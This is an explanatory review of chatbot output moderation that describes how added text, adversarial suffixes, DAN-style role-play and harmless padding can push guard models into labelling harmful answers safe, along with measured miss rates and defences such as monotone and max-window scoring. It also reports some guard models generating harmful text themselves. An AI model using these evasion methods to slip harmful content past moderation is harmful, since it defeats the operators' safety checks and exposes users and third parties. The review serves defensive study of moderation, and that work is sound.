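# Text added to chatbot answers to mislead output moderation, and the defences against it

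## How a chatbot's answer is moderated before the user sees it

Output moderation means checking a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. The company that runs the chatbot usually does this with a moderation model (also called a guard model or safety classifier), a separate model that labels text as allowed or harmful. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, and output moderation is meant to catch the harmful answers that result.

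Some users try to get past the check by having the chatbot write extra text around a harmful answer. This text is meant to make the moderation model allow an answer it would otherwise have labelled harmful, and it gives the user no information. It may consist of instructions, role-play, or a string of characters that looks like nonsense to a person.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. An input check screens the question before it reaches the chatbot, and the system can refuse immediately if the question looks like an attempt to get something harmful. This question passes, since most people who ask it want to avoid an accident. The chatbot then writes an answer, which an output check screens before the system either shows it to the user or withholds it.

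Such a check is generally called a guardrail, which *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether, and how, to act on them to reduce risk. In the arrangement the paper describes, an answer that complies with the rules goes straight to the user, while an unsafe one triggers a block or a preset warning. OpenAI's current guide for developers describes a service that returns separate results for the input and the output, and it advises developers to review them before showing the answer to anyone. The guide treats the results as signals for the developer's own policy, which might be to send a doubtful answer to a human reviewer. Automatically blocking every flagged answer would stop some harmless ones, because even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful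 thing it is refusing to help with.

Questions and answers are checked separately because an innocent question can get a dangerous answer, and a harmful question can get an appropriate refusal. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's moderation model of that name, treats judging a question and judging an answer as different tasks, since users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly supply them. The same model does both tasks, with different wording in its instructions for each.

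The simplest output check waits for the whole answer. A streaming classifier updates its score as the chatbot generates each part, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Either check works only if the rest of the software acts on its result. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who seemed to have beaten a system that Anthropic built and then paid outsiders to attack. The moderation model had flagged the harmful content, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the flag.

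### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many moderation models give each text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning greater confidence that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system withholds any answer whose score reaches it. The false negative rate is the share of harmful answers that the model labels safe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful.

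The counts below are invented. They show one moderation model at two thresholds, reading the same 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless answers.

| Threshold | Harmful, withheld | Harmful, released | Harmless, withheld | Harmless, released | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9,900 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 9,990 | 30% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold withholds fewer harmless answers but lets more harmful ones through. At the lower threshold, the false positive rate is 1 percent, yet more than half of the withheld answers (100 of 190) are harmless because harmless answers are so much more common. If fewer than one in a hundred answers are harmful, an even larger share of the withheld answers are harmless.

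Operators therefore often start from the number of wrong refusals they can accept. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds of several later systems so that they would flag or refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Sharma and colleagues reported that the 2025 system had raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or fewer than four extra refusals per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues still list this increase, along with the computing power the system needed, among the things that limited its practical use.

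The threshold also determines how far added text must lower a harmful answer's score to get it past moderation. If an answer scores 0.85, the text must cut the score by more than 0.35 when the threshold is 0.5, but by only just over 0.05 when the threshold is 0.8. An operator who raises the threshold for the sake of ordinary users therefore also makes it easier for other users to get harmful answers through. The false negative rate is a poor guide to how often the model will miss answers that a user has worded to mislead it, because it is an average over whatever answers the testers happened to collect.

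A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that the text is harmful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the texts with that score are harmful. A model can classify well without being calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several moderation models by F1, a figure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, and an older one, WildGuard, had almost the same F1, at 84.91 and 84.83. But WildGuard ranked worse on measures of how closely the stated probabilities matched the true labels, including one that penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

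Moderation quality also varies by subject. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results by category for the company's free moderation model, using a measure from 0 to 1 that summarises performance across all thresholds. In tests from September 2024, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Using a single threshold for all categories would hide differences this large.

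### A number or a verdict in words

OpenAI's free model is of the older type. Its developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text, label them according to a policy, and train the model to tell the two apart. The model is never given the policy, so it has to infer the rules from the examples. It outputs a score for each category and a flag.

Other moderation models write their verdict in words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one that reads a written policy and the content to judge, then writes out its reasoning and a conclusion. A developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. It takes more time and computing power than a classifier, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In some areas, such as biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and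 sends only the content they flag to its internal version of the model.

The two types overlap. Llama Guard receives written guidelines and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the relevant categories if the answer is "unsafe". But a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and Inan and colleagues note that the probability of that first word can serve as a score. Designers don't always use this score. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes most existing systems, including Llama Guard 3, as turning a fixed text into a fixed label.

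*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a family of moderation models with two versions, one that writes its verdict and a streaming one with an extra component that classifies each token. Both add a middle label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), which amounts to choosing between two thresholds. Neither mode scores higher on every test set. On user prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest model that writes its verdict had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it had 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The people who label test sets disagree about what counts as harmful, so any error rate depends on their judgement.

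Added text is a particular concern for moderators that work from written instructions, because they receive both the instructions and the answer they judge as text in the same input.

### Jailbreaks, DAN prompts, suffixes and injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets round its safeguards. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which in effect gives the user a chatbot with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues define it as a jailbreak that reliably draws out detailed harmful information for the vast majority of queries in a subject area.

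A "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt tells the chatbot to play a character to whom the usual rules don't apply. People have written many variants. A DAN-style prefix is any opening text that tells a model to play such a character.

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that someone adds to the end of a text to change how a model processes it. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that a single suffix could make a model much more likely to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Some suffixes also worked on models the researchers had not used to find them.

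Prompt injection happens when a model receives text as data and treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gave the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Current language models don't enforce a boundary between a developer's instructions and the material pasted in beneath them, although developers tend to assume a firm one. This is because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it.

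People first used DAN prompts and adversarial suffixes against chatbots. But a moderation model is often a language model too, so there is no obvious reason it would be immune to them.

### Checking the prompt, then checking the answer

People proposed using one language model to guard another within days of ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022, Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman suggested vetting prompts with a separate model in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. If this evaluator rejects a prompt, the user gets an error message. Otherwise, the prompt goes to ChatGPT. For their trial, they used ChatGPT itself as the evaluator, told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a security-minded AI safety researcher well known for his pessimism about AI, and warned it that hackers had written some of the prompts.

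It stopped the jailbreaks they tried, though they admitted that their testing was limited. They estimated a 95 percent chance that someone would break this exact version within a week. Readers then reported ways past it. Readers also found that it refused harmless requests, including all four that one reader sent.

In a note added to the post, the authors explain that many of the successful attacks confused the evaluator about which text was the user's prompt and which was the instructions for judging it. They compared this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. They expected the problem to be fixed in the long run, perhaps by retraining the model so that it could never mistake a user's prompt for anything else. In the meantime, they suggested marking the start and end of the prompt with a random sequence. Three years later, David C was much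 less hopeful. Databases can be designed to keep commands separate from data, but he argued that language models have no equivalent and that prompt injection may never go away in the same way.

The evaluator had to read the attacker's own words. *LLM Self Defense* (Helbling, Phute and colleagues, 2023) checks the chatbot's answer instead. One model answers the user, and a second model, which may be another copy of the first, receives the answer with a short yes-or-no question asking whether the content is harmful. The second model needs no extra training and never sees the user's prompt. A DAN prompt or a suffix acts on the model that reads it, so the prompt should have less influence on the verdict if the second model reads only the answer, though the paper rightly qualifies this with "potentially".

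In a small experiment, an uncensored version of the open model Vicuña answered 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, and four other models judged the answers. Claude caught 19 of the 20 harmful answers and GPT-3.5 caught 18, and neither flagged a harmless one. Llama 2 refused to judge 17 of the 40; if each refusal counts as a flag, its accuracy was about 81 percent. All four missed the same harmful answer. Its prompt was plainly malicious, but the answer was ambiguous when read alone, so hiding the prompt from the judge can make harmful answers harder to detect.

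Twenty harmless answers are also too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably. A model that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of making no mistakes on twenty. A bigger limitation is that the uncensored Vicuña model needed no tricking, and its answers contained no added text aimed at the judge. The results show that a language model can recognise openly harmful writing, but they don't test whether it still does so when someone is trying to prevent it.

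Chatbots routinely follow instructions about the form of an answer, such as to write it as a letter, open with a greeting or put a notice at the bottom. A user can in the same way ask for text meant to mislead the moderation model. Hiding the prompt from that model prevents the user from addressing it directly, but the user can still reach it through the chatbot's answer. This is harder, because the request has to pass the input check, if there is one, and the chatbot has to comply and reproduce the text closely enough for it to work. But once the text is in the answer, the moderation model must read it, because the answer is what it checks.

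Some sets of moderation labels have no category for text added to an answer to mislead the moderation model. Qwen3Guard has a "jailbreak" category for attempts to override a model's instructions, but *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* restricts it to inputs and has the model classify outputs by the harm they might do. Sharma and colleagues addressed a related problem by training their input check to block requests for answers in code or another disguise that nobody could understand without seeing the question. Cunningham and colleagues later stopped judging answers in isolation and used an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it. The moderation model therefore sees the user's prompt again, which the 2023 design was meant to prevent.

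## Why added text can change a moderation model's verdict

Let y stand for a harmful answer, a for any text placed before it and b for any text placed after it. The moderation model is a function g that gives each text a score, and t is the threshold for withholding an answer. Added text defeats the check when

g(y) ≥ t, but g(a + y + b) < t

where the plus sign means joining the texts end to end. Either a or b can be empty. The harmful answer is still there word for word, and the user can read all of it. If the threshold is 0.5 and a harmful answer scores 0.9 alone but 0.3 with text around it, moderation has failed in this way.

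If a harmful answer y scores below the threshold on its own, the added text did not cause the model to miss it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, compared several safety judges, which are models that label text as harmful or safe, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge had flagged the same item without it. When they sent the judges some items again unchanged, the five general-purpose language models among them changed their verdicts on 4.0 to 8.6 percent of the repeats, so an attack that seems to change 5 percent of verdicts may have had no effect.

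The definition also assumes that y is as harmful inside the longer text as it was alone. People have to judge whether this is true, because the model's own score is in doubt. This is usually easy, since instructions for a crime work just as well with a paragraph about gardening below them.

Added text can lower a moderation model's harm score for three reasons. The model may treat the text as an instruction, a meaningless string may shift the learned score, or harmless text may outweigh the harmful passage.

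### Added text as an instruction

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the formula for getting a score from a moderation model that writes its verdict in words. The model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to each word it could write next. If u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe", then

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

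The score depends only on the gap between u and s, regardless of why that gap changed. A gap of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90, and a gap of zero gives 0.50. If the answer includes an instruction on what the model should write and the model follows it, s rises and the score falls, just as it would for a harmless answer.

Added text can also make a false claim about the answer, such as that it has already passed a check, which can lead the model to a wrong verdict without giving it an instruction. Li and colleagues found that the effect of such claims depended on the task. False claims got no harmful requests past Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text, but the same kind of claim got about a fifth of the phishing emails Jev had flagged through. The researchers suggest that Jev does best when there is one clear thing to check for, while detecting phishing requires weighing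 the sender, links, urgency and tone together.

Direct orders have had little effect on most of the judges tested. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) added text to 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, and left the original content in place. When the added text only asked for a safe verdict, each of the four specialised judges they tested missed at most one extra harmful answer out of 50, but the same approach succeeded against a general-purpose judge. Training on a single task probably makes a model less likely to follow other instructions. In the tests by Li and colleagues, which used requests instead of answers, direct orders reversed at most 6 percent of any judge's blocks. These orders were crude, though, and the results don't show how well better ones would work.

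Separating instructions from data can help with this cause, but it does nothing about the other two.

### Strings that shift the learned score

A moderation model learns whatever features distinguish the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, some of which have little to do with harm. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds them up. Suppose the weights in a harmful message add up to 3 and the classifier flags anything above zero. If an ordinary word has a weight of −0.5 because it was common in the harmless examples, adding seven copies of it brings the total to −0.5 and the message passes. The copies have no bearing on whether the message is harmful, and a human reader would ignore them.

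*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites work from 2005 in which Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding a few words typical of legitimate email. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a linear detector for emails that try to give orders to an AI assistant. Padding the attacks with random harmless emails did not reduce the share it caught. Padding them with the words that had the most negative weights in the detector did reduce it, even though these were everyday words. The drop therefore came from the choice of words rather than the amount of added text.

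In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the text around it, so no word has a fixed weight. The network produces a score for every possible string, including strings unlike anything in its training data, and ordinary training does not ensure that adding a meaningless string leaves the score unchanged. An adversarial suffix exploits this. Liu and colleagues traced some of the unreliable confidence of moderation models to single tokens that could sway a prediction.

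They also found that several widely used moderation models made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. A score near 1 may not mean a wide safety margin, because of how the score is calculated from the logits. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.90 takes a change of about 2.4 in the gap between the logits, and lowering it from 0.90 to 0.50 takes only 2.2. Added text that seems to have barely moved the score may therefore have already made half the change in the gap needed to get the answer through.

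Developers can remove some of these accidental associations when they choose the training data. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a detector of harmful prompts on harmful and harmless examples, both placed in jailbreak templates. The template then didn't indicate the right label, so the detector had to rely on the request inside it. This only works for the kinds of wrapping text that the developer has thought to include in the training data.

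### Harmless text that outweighs the harmful passage

Suppose a classifier scores each token separately and takes the average. Each token in a 100-token harmful passage scores 0.9, and someone adds 400 harmless tokens that score 0.05 each. The average falls from 0.9 to (90 + 20) / 500 = 0.22, although the highest token score is still 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, 89 harmless tokens would have been enough to get the passage through.

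| Harmless tokens added | Average | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 95 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 110 | 0.9 |
| 1,900 | 0.09 | 185 | 0.9 |

The sum never falls in this example, but a harmless answer of 1,800 tokens also adds up to 90, so a classifier that used the sum would treat it like the harmful passage. *DataShield* (2026) compares the three methods for finding risky passages in training data and describes the same trade-off, in which the mean can dilute a short risky passage and the sum favours long segments. Taking the maximum gave the best results on all four models in the comparison.

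A moderation model that writes its verdict reads the whole text and learns which parts to give weight to, but some simpler detectors average token scores across the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes, small classifiers that read a chatbot's internal numerical states instead of its text, on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 13.69 percent of short attacks. It missed 99.13 percent when the researchers placed attacks among large amounts of software code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

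Learning to give some tokens more weight than others did not solve the problem on its own. Another probe did this with attention, and it still missed 87.88 percent of the long attacks after training on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training reduced that to 1.34 percent, but the training cost 22 times as much.

Full moderation models vary in how easily added text misleads them. Eiras and colleagues found that appending a harmless answer misled some judges far more than asking for a safe verdict did, and that one judge missed more harmful answers as the appended text got longer. Li and colleagues saw almost no effect when they padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, but their judges were newer and were judging requests rather than answers. Li and colleagues caution that this result is weaker than it looks, because they had meant to compare borderline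 cases with clear ones and later found that their supposedly borderline cases were further from the boundary.

A wrong verdict does not show what caused it. A harmless paragraph might outweigh the harmful passage, or it might happen to resemble the safe examples in the training data. Varying the added text helps to distinguish these causes. If random harmless text changes the verdict, and larger amounts work better, the passage is probably being outweighed. If only particular strings work, the problem is more likely to be in how the model learned to score text.

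Taking the maximum token score stops harmless tokens from diluting harmful ones, but it also means that one wrongly high score can get a harmless text flagged. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 wrongly gets a high score, independently of the others. A harmless answer of 500 tokens then has about a 5 percent chance of containing such a token, and a harmless text of 50,000 tokens has a chance above 99 percent. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues built around the maximum missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14 percent of long harmless prompts. They did better by averaging the scores within ten-token windows and taking the highest average, which reduces the effect of one wrong score but still detects a harmful passage that fills several windows. This method missed 3.03 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.23 percent of the long harmless prompts.

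### A score that added text cannot lower

A defender wants added text never to lower the score of a harmful answer:

g(a + y + b) ≥ g(y), for every a and b

A function like this is monotone, meaning that added material can raise its value or leave it unchanged but cannot lower it. An answer that scores above the threshold therefore stays above it, whatever threshold the operator chooses. This is a stricter condition than the defender needs for any one threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 does no harm.

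The idea comes from malware detection, where attackers often add harmless code to a malicious program because removing code might break it. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), the aim is that injected content should only be able to make a malicious item look more malicious. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can make a flagged program pass. They show that a monotone classifier is robust if the attacker can only increase the values of the features it uses. Conversely, they prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier working on some transformed set of features.

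This rules out features that measure proportions, because an attacker who can't delete a suspicious item can still shrink its share of the whole by adding other things. An average over tokens has the same weakness.

A detector that takes the maximum can still be misled if its final layer has negative weights. Herzog and colleagues tested this on Android malware, with a detector that encodes each feature of an app separately, keeps the highest values and passes them to a final layer that calculates the score. Adding harmless code could not reduce any of those values, but it could raise some that the final layer treated as signs of a harmless app. The best-informed attacker got about 96 percent of the malware it had previously detected past the detector. When the researchers restricted the final layer to weights of zero or more, none of their attacks worked.

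That protection lowered the detector's F1 score on ordinary apps, with no attacker involved, from 48.1 to 38.4, because the detector could no longer use harmless features as evidence. The guarantee also relies on encoding each feature separately, which is reasonable for a list of the permissions an app requests but much less so for sentences, whose meaning depends on their order and on what surrounds them. Discussing earlier work on spam, Herzog and colleagues point out that a filter that divides a message into segments and takes the highest score is still vulnerable if added words can lower the score of the segment they join.

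Scoring every unbroken passage of an answer separately and keeping the highest score would, in principle, make any moderation model monotone. Each passage in y is also in a + y + b, so adding a and b cannot lower the highest score. But an answer of 500 tokens contains 125,250 such passages, and each is another chance for a false positive. A streaming classifier that keeps the highest score it has reached is similar and needs less computation, but it always starts reading at the beginning of the answer, so it cannot score y without a. Judging passages in isolation also ignores their context, which is sometimes what makes them harmless.

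### Quotation, rebuttal and fiction

A threat sent to a shopkeeper is harmful, but a newspaper report that quotes it is news. A monotone model must score the report at least as high as the threat alone, so any threshold that blocks the threat also blocks the report.

Rebuttal causes the same difficulty. An answer might begin by saying that bleach and ammonia make a stronger cleaner when mixed, then explain that this is a dangerous myth because the mixture gives off toxic gas. The opening sentence alone is advice that could injure someone, but the whole answer is a safety warning, so the later text should lower the moderation model's score.

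Putting an answer inside a story sometimes removes the harm, but not always. A villain's threat in a short story doesn't threaten anybody. But if the villain explains how to carry out an attack and the explanation would work in real life, the reader can use it. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their test answers as stories, then asked people to label the results without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones in every case, so the stories made no difference to the harm in these answers. Yet three of the four judge models missed more harmful answers after the rewrite, and one model's miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent.

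A threat, an insult or a false claim does harm through what it says to someone, which quotation or correction can change. Usable instructions do harm through what they enable a reader to do, and they remain just as usable when they are put in quotation marks or followed by disapproval or a general disclaimer. The monotone property is therefore a sensible requirement for dangerous instructions but a poor one for threats, harassment and misinformation. There are exceptions even for instructions, since a later correction might replace a dangerous step with a safe one.

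Requests differ from finished answers because added text can change what the user is asking for. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, a sentence narrowed a harmful request to something milder, and some judges let many more of the messages through. The researchers say this was not necessarily a mistake, since an answer to the milder request might do little harm. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a finished answer that already contains dangerous details, because adding a sentence that calls it a general overview doesn't remove them.

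A defender might therefore let context change a borderline verdict but not a confident one. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* defines a requirement of this kind. Features that an attacker can easily alter may affect borderline results, but changing them must not clear an item that the classifier has marked as malicious with high confidence, such as 0.98. In moderation, a rebuttal could then clear a doubtful sentence, but added text could not clear an obviously dangerous set of instructions. This would require well-calibrated scores. If a model scores nearly everything it flags close to 1, as several of those tested by Liu and colleagues tend to, context could change hardly any of those verdicts.

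### How disguised answers differ

A user can also try to get a harmful answer past moderation by having the chatbot disguise it, for example by encoding it. The moderation model then receives the disguised text instead of y, and the user decodes it afterwards. Scoring passages separately does not help, because no passage looks harmful. To recognise the harm, the moderation model has to undo the disguise or be given the part of the conversation that explains it.

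Herzog and colleagues' guarantee for monotone detectors holds only if everything available to the detector before the attack is still available afterwards. They exclude removal and obfuscation from the attacks they consider because both can take away the evidence that the detector relies on.

Added text leaves the harmful passage in the answer in plain language. A moderation model that flagged the passage alone would flag it again if the model could separate it from the added text. The defender has to find the passage without also withholding news reports and safety warnings that contain similar sentences.

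## What has been measured, on moderation models alone and on whole systems

The test of 100 chatbot answers by Eiras and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on output moderation. Two other studies covered more moderation models, but they changed users' prompts rather than chatbot answers, so their evidence on output moderation is only indirect. A fourth study ran jailbreaks through complete systems that filtered both the chatbot's input and its output.

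### Text added to 100 answers

Eiras and colleagues took 100 answers from JailbreakBench, a public collection that includes 300 chatbot answers, each labelled by three people. The majority had labelled 50 of the 100 harmful and the other 50 harmless. The researchers tested four specialised judges on these answers, first unchanged and then with three kinds of addition: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and a judge built for a test suite called HarmBench. The table gives the false negative rates.

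| Judge | Unchanged | Request for a safe verdict | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The request for a safe verdict had almost no effect. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four models on unchanged answers, missing only one of the 50 harmful ones, but it missed all 50 when harmless text was added after the answer. It also stopped flagging any of the harmless answers, so it called all 100 answers safe.

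The effect of added text varied among the other judges. ShieldGemma missed 25 harmful answers without added text, 14 when harmless text followed the answer, and 45 when there was harmless text on both sides. The HarmBench judge missed twice as many answers as usual with text after them, but no more than usual with text on both sides. It seemed the most robust of the four, which Eiras and colleagues had expected because its developers had tested it for robustness. But its false negative rate reached 0.94 when the researchers lengthened the text after the answer to at least 8,000 characters.

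Selene Mini is a general-purpose judge that a developer can instruct to grade answers on any criterion. It missed 6 percent of the harmful answers when they were unchanged, 34 percent when a very long harmless text followed them, and 42 percent when they had harmless text on both sides, even though it could also read the user's request.

The request for a safe verdict raised Selene Mini's false negative rate to 0.90, which Eiras and colleagues count as a success for the simplest of their attacks. But its false positive rate also rose, from 0.16 to 0.90. A judge that followed the request would have called everything safe, reducing its false positive rate to zero. Selene Mini instead got about nine in ten answers of both kinds wrong. This may be because the added text used "yes" to mean safe, while the judge's own instructions used it to mean harmful. A judge that detected harm correctly but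 took its meaning of "yes" from the added text would produce this pattern. In a live system, an operator would soon notice the judge blocking nine in ten harmless answers.

The experiment does not establish why the harmless text worked so well on WildGuard. The text was worded like a refusal, with remarks about safety and ethics. Most answers that contain a refusal are harmless, so a judge can learn to treat this wording as a sign of safety, and adding it would then shift the learned score. The HarmBench judge's decline as the text got longer looks more like harmless text outweighing the harmful passage. Separating these two explanations would require a test with neutral text of the same length, which the study did not include.

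*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) can make this distinction because it inserts both refusals and other text into harmful answers. It uses three common refusal phrases, drawn from WildGuard's training data, and three phrases that are not refusals. The answers come from two test sets, which contain 282 and 394 harmful answers. If only the refusals change verdicts, the judge has learned a shortcut, and if both kinds of phrase do, inserting almost any text may be enough. The main measure counts an answer as flipped when at least one of the three refusal phrases changes the verdict on it, so it will be higher than the rate for any single phrase.

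The test by Eiras and colleagues used only 50 harmful answers, so each answer changes a rate by two percentage points. WildGuard's collapse is far too large to be due to chance, but Llama Guard 3's rise from 0.04 to 0.08 is a difference of two answers and may mean nothing. The judges' good results on unchanged answers are also uncertain, because one miss in 50 is compatible with an underlying false negative rate of about 10 percent. All four judges are open models from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

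The researchers also pasted the text into the answers themselves. They thought it highly likely that a prompt could make at least some chatbots write such text, but they did not test this. Their results therefore show what happens once the text is in an answer, but not how often a user could get a chatbot to write it.

### Tests on prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models on 100 plainly unsafe prompts. Thirteen were specialised moderation models, and two were versions of the general-purpose model Mistral with different instructions. The researchers placed each prompt inside 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online and asked the models to classify the results. Many of the templates rely on role-play, as DAN prompts do.

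A typical template had little effect. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 missed about 10 percent of the wrapped requests, compared with 1 percent of the plain ones. But a user needs only one template that works. When a request was counted as missed if any of the 84 templates got it past the model, nine of the 15 models missed all 100 requests.

IBM's four Granite Guardian models and MD-Judge, an academic model, held up best. To check whether these models had recognised the unsafe requests or only the templates around them, Bassani and Sanchez put 100 safe requests in the same templates. MD-Judge, which had missed none of the unsafe ones, flagged 89 percent of the safe ones. The Granite Guardian models flagged between 22 and 85 percent, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 percent. Some operators might be glad to block any prompt in a jailbreak template, whatever it asks, but a model that reacts to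 templates depends on having seen similar ones before.

Bassani and Sanchez also tested the four Granite Guardian models on a published template that wraps a request in several layers of fiction. The models missed at most 2 percent of the unsafe requests. When the researchers rewrote the template but kept its logic, one model went from missing none of the requests to missing 98 percent, and the other three missed between 29 and 52 percent. The researchers concluded that the models had probably been trained on the original template or something similar.

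Adversarial suffixes were harder to resist. On average, a one-token suffix got 44.5 percent of the unsafe prompts past a model, and a four-token suffix got at least 81 percent past every model. The researchers searched for suffixes against each model directly, which is a severe test because attackers usually can't inspect a commercial service's moderation model.

Bassani and Sanchez warn that a prompt that gets past a moderation model may not produce an unsafe answer, because the chatbot may still refuse. They also caution that models with good results may miss subtler unsafe prompts, since the ones in their test were blunt.

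*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) mainly examines how moderation models handle unfamiliar prompts. Young tested ten openly available models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a request as business or research. The best model overall, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, classified 91.0 percent of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8 percent of the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1 to 41.5 percent. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for a Granite Guardian model that classified only 56.2 percent of the public prompts correctly.

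Accuracy on the two sets is hard to compare because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A model that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it has seen none of the prompts before. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, from 51.1 to 24.8 percent. Calculated from Young's totals, its detection rate was about 21 or 22 percent for harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent for harmful new ones, so it may not have got worse at catching them. Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but only between 29 and 36 percent of the harmful new ones by the same calculation.

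Young suspects that some models had been trained on the public prompts, but he acknowledges that the new prompts may be of a different kind. They are less clear-cut. One of his examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would want their chatbot to answer. Some of the errors on the new prompts may therefore be disagreements about which prompts are acceptable, although the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with one another.

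Two of the models sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it, and wrote harmful material when the request was harmful. NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model did this in 13.6 percent of its responses and one of the Granite Guardian models in 11.1 percent. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational replies and checked a sample by hand. He attributes them to the models' origins as general-purpose assistants, since certain wordings can make such models go back to answering prompts.

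He regards this as worse than an ordinary miss because the safeguard itself produces harmful text. In most systems, though, only the surrounding software reads the moderation model's reply. The more practical danger is that the reply contains no verdict. If the software withholds everything that lacks a clear "safe", the failure becomes a false positive. If it withholds only what the model clearly marks "unsafe", the harmful text gets through. In output moderation, an answer containing a question or a task might cause the same behaviour, but neither prompt study tested this.

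Results on prompts may not even show which moderation model would do best on answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the same five models on both. The study was about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to a user's question before the chatbot answers. The researchers compared each model's verdicts on 6,795 harmful questions and more than 54,000 answers from eight chatbots, with and without five Wikipedia passages added to the question. The answers stayed the same.

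The passages changed an average of 10.9 percent of verdicts on questions and 8.4 percent on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five models on questions, with 24 percent of its verdicts changed, but the most stable of the three Llama Guard models on answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable on questions but the least stable on answers, with about 15 percent changed. An operator who chose an output moderation model based on its results on questions could easily choose the wrong one.

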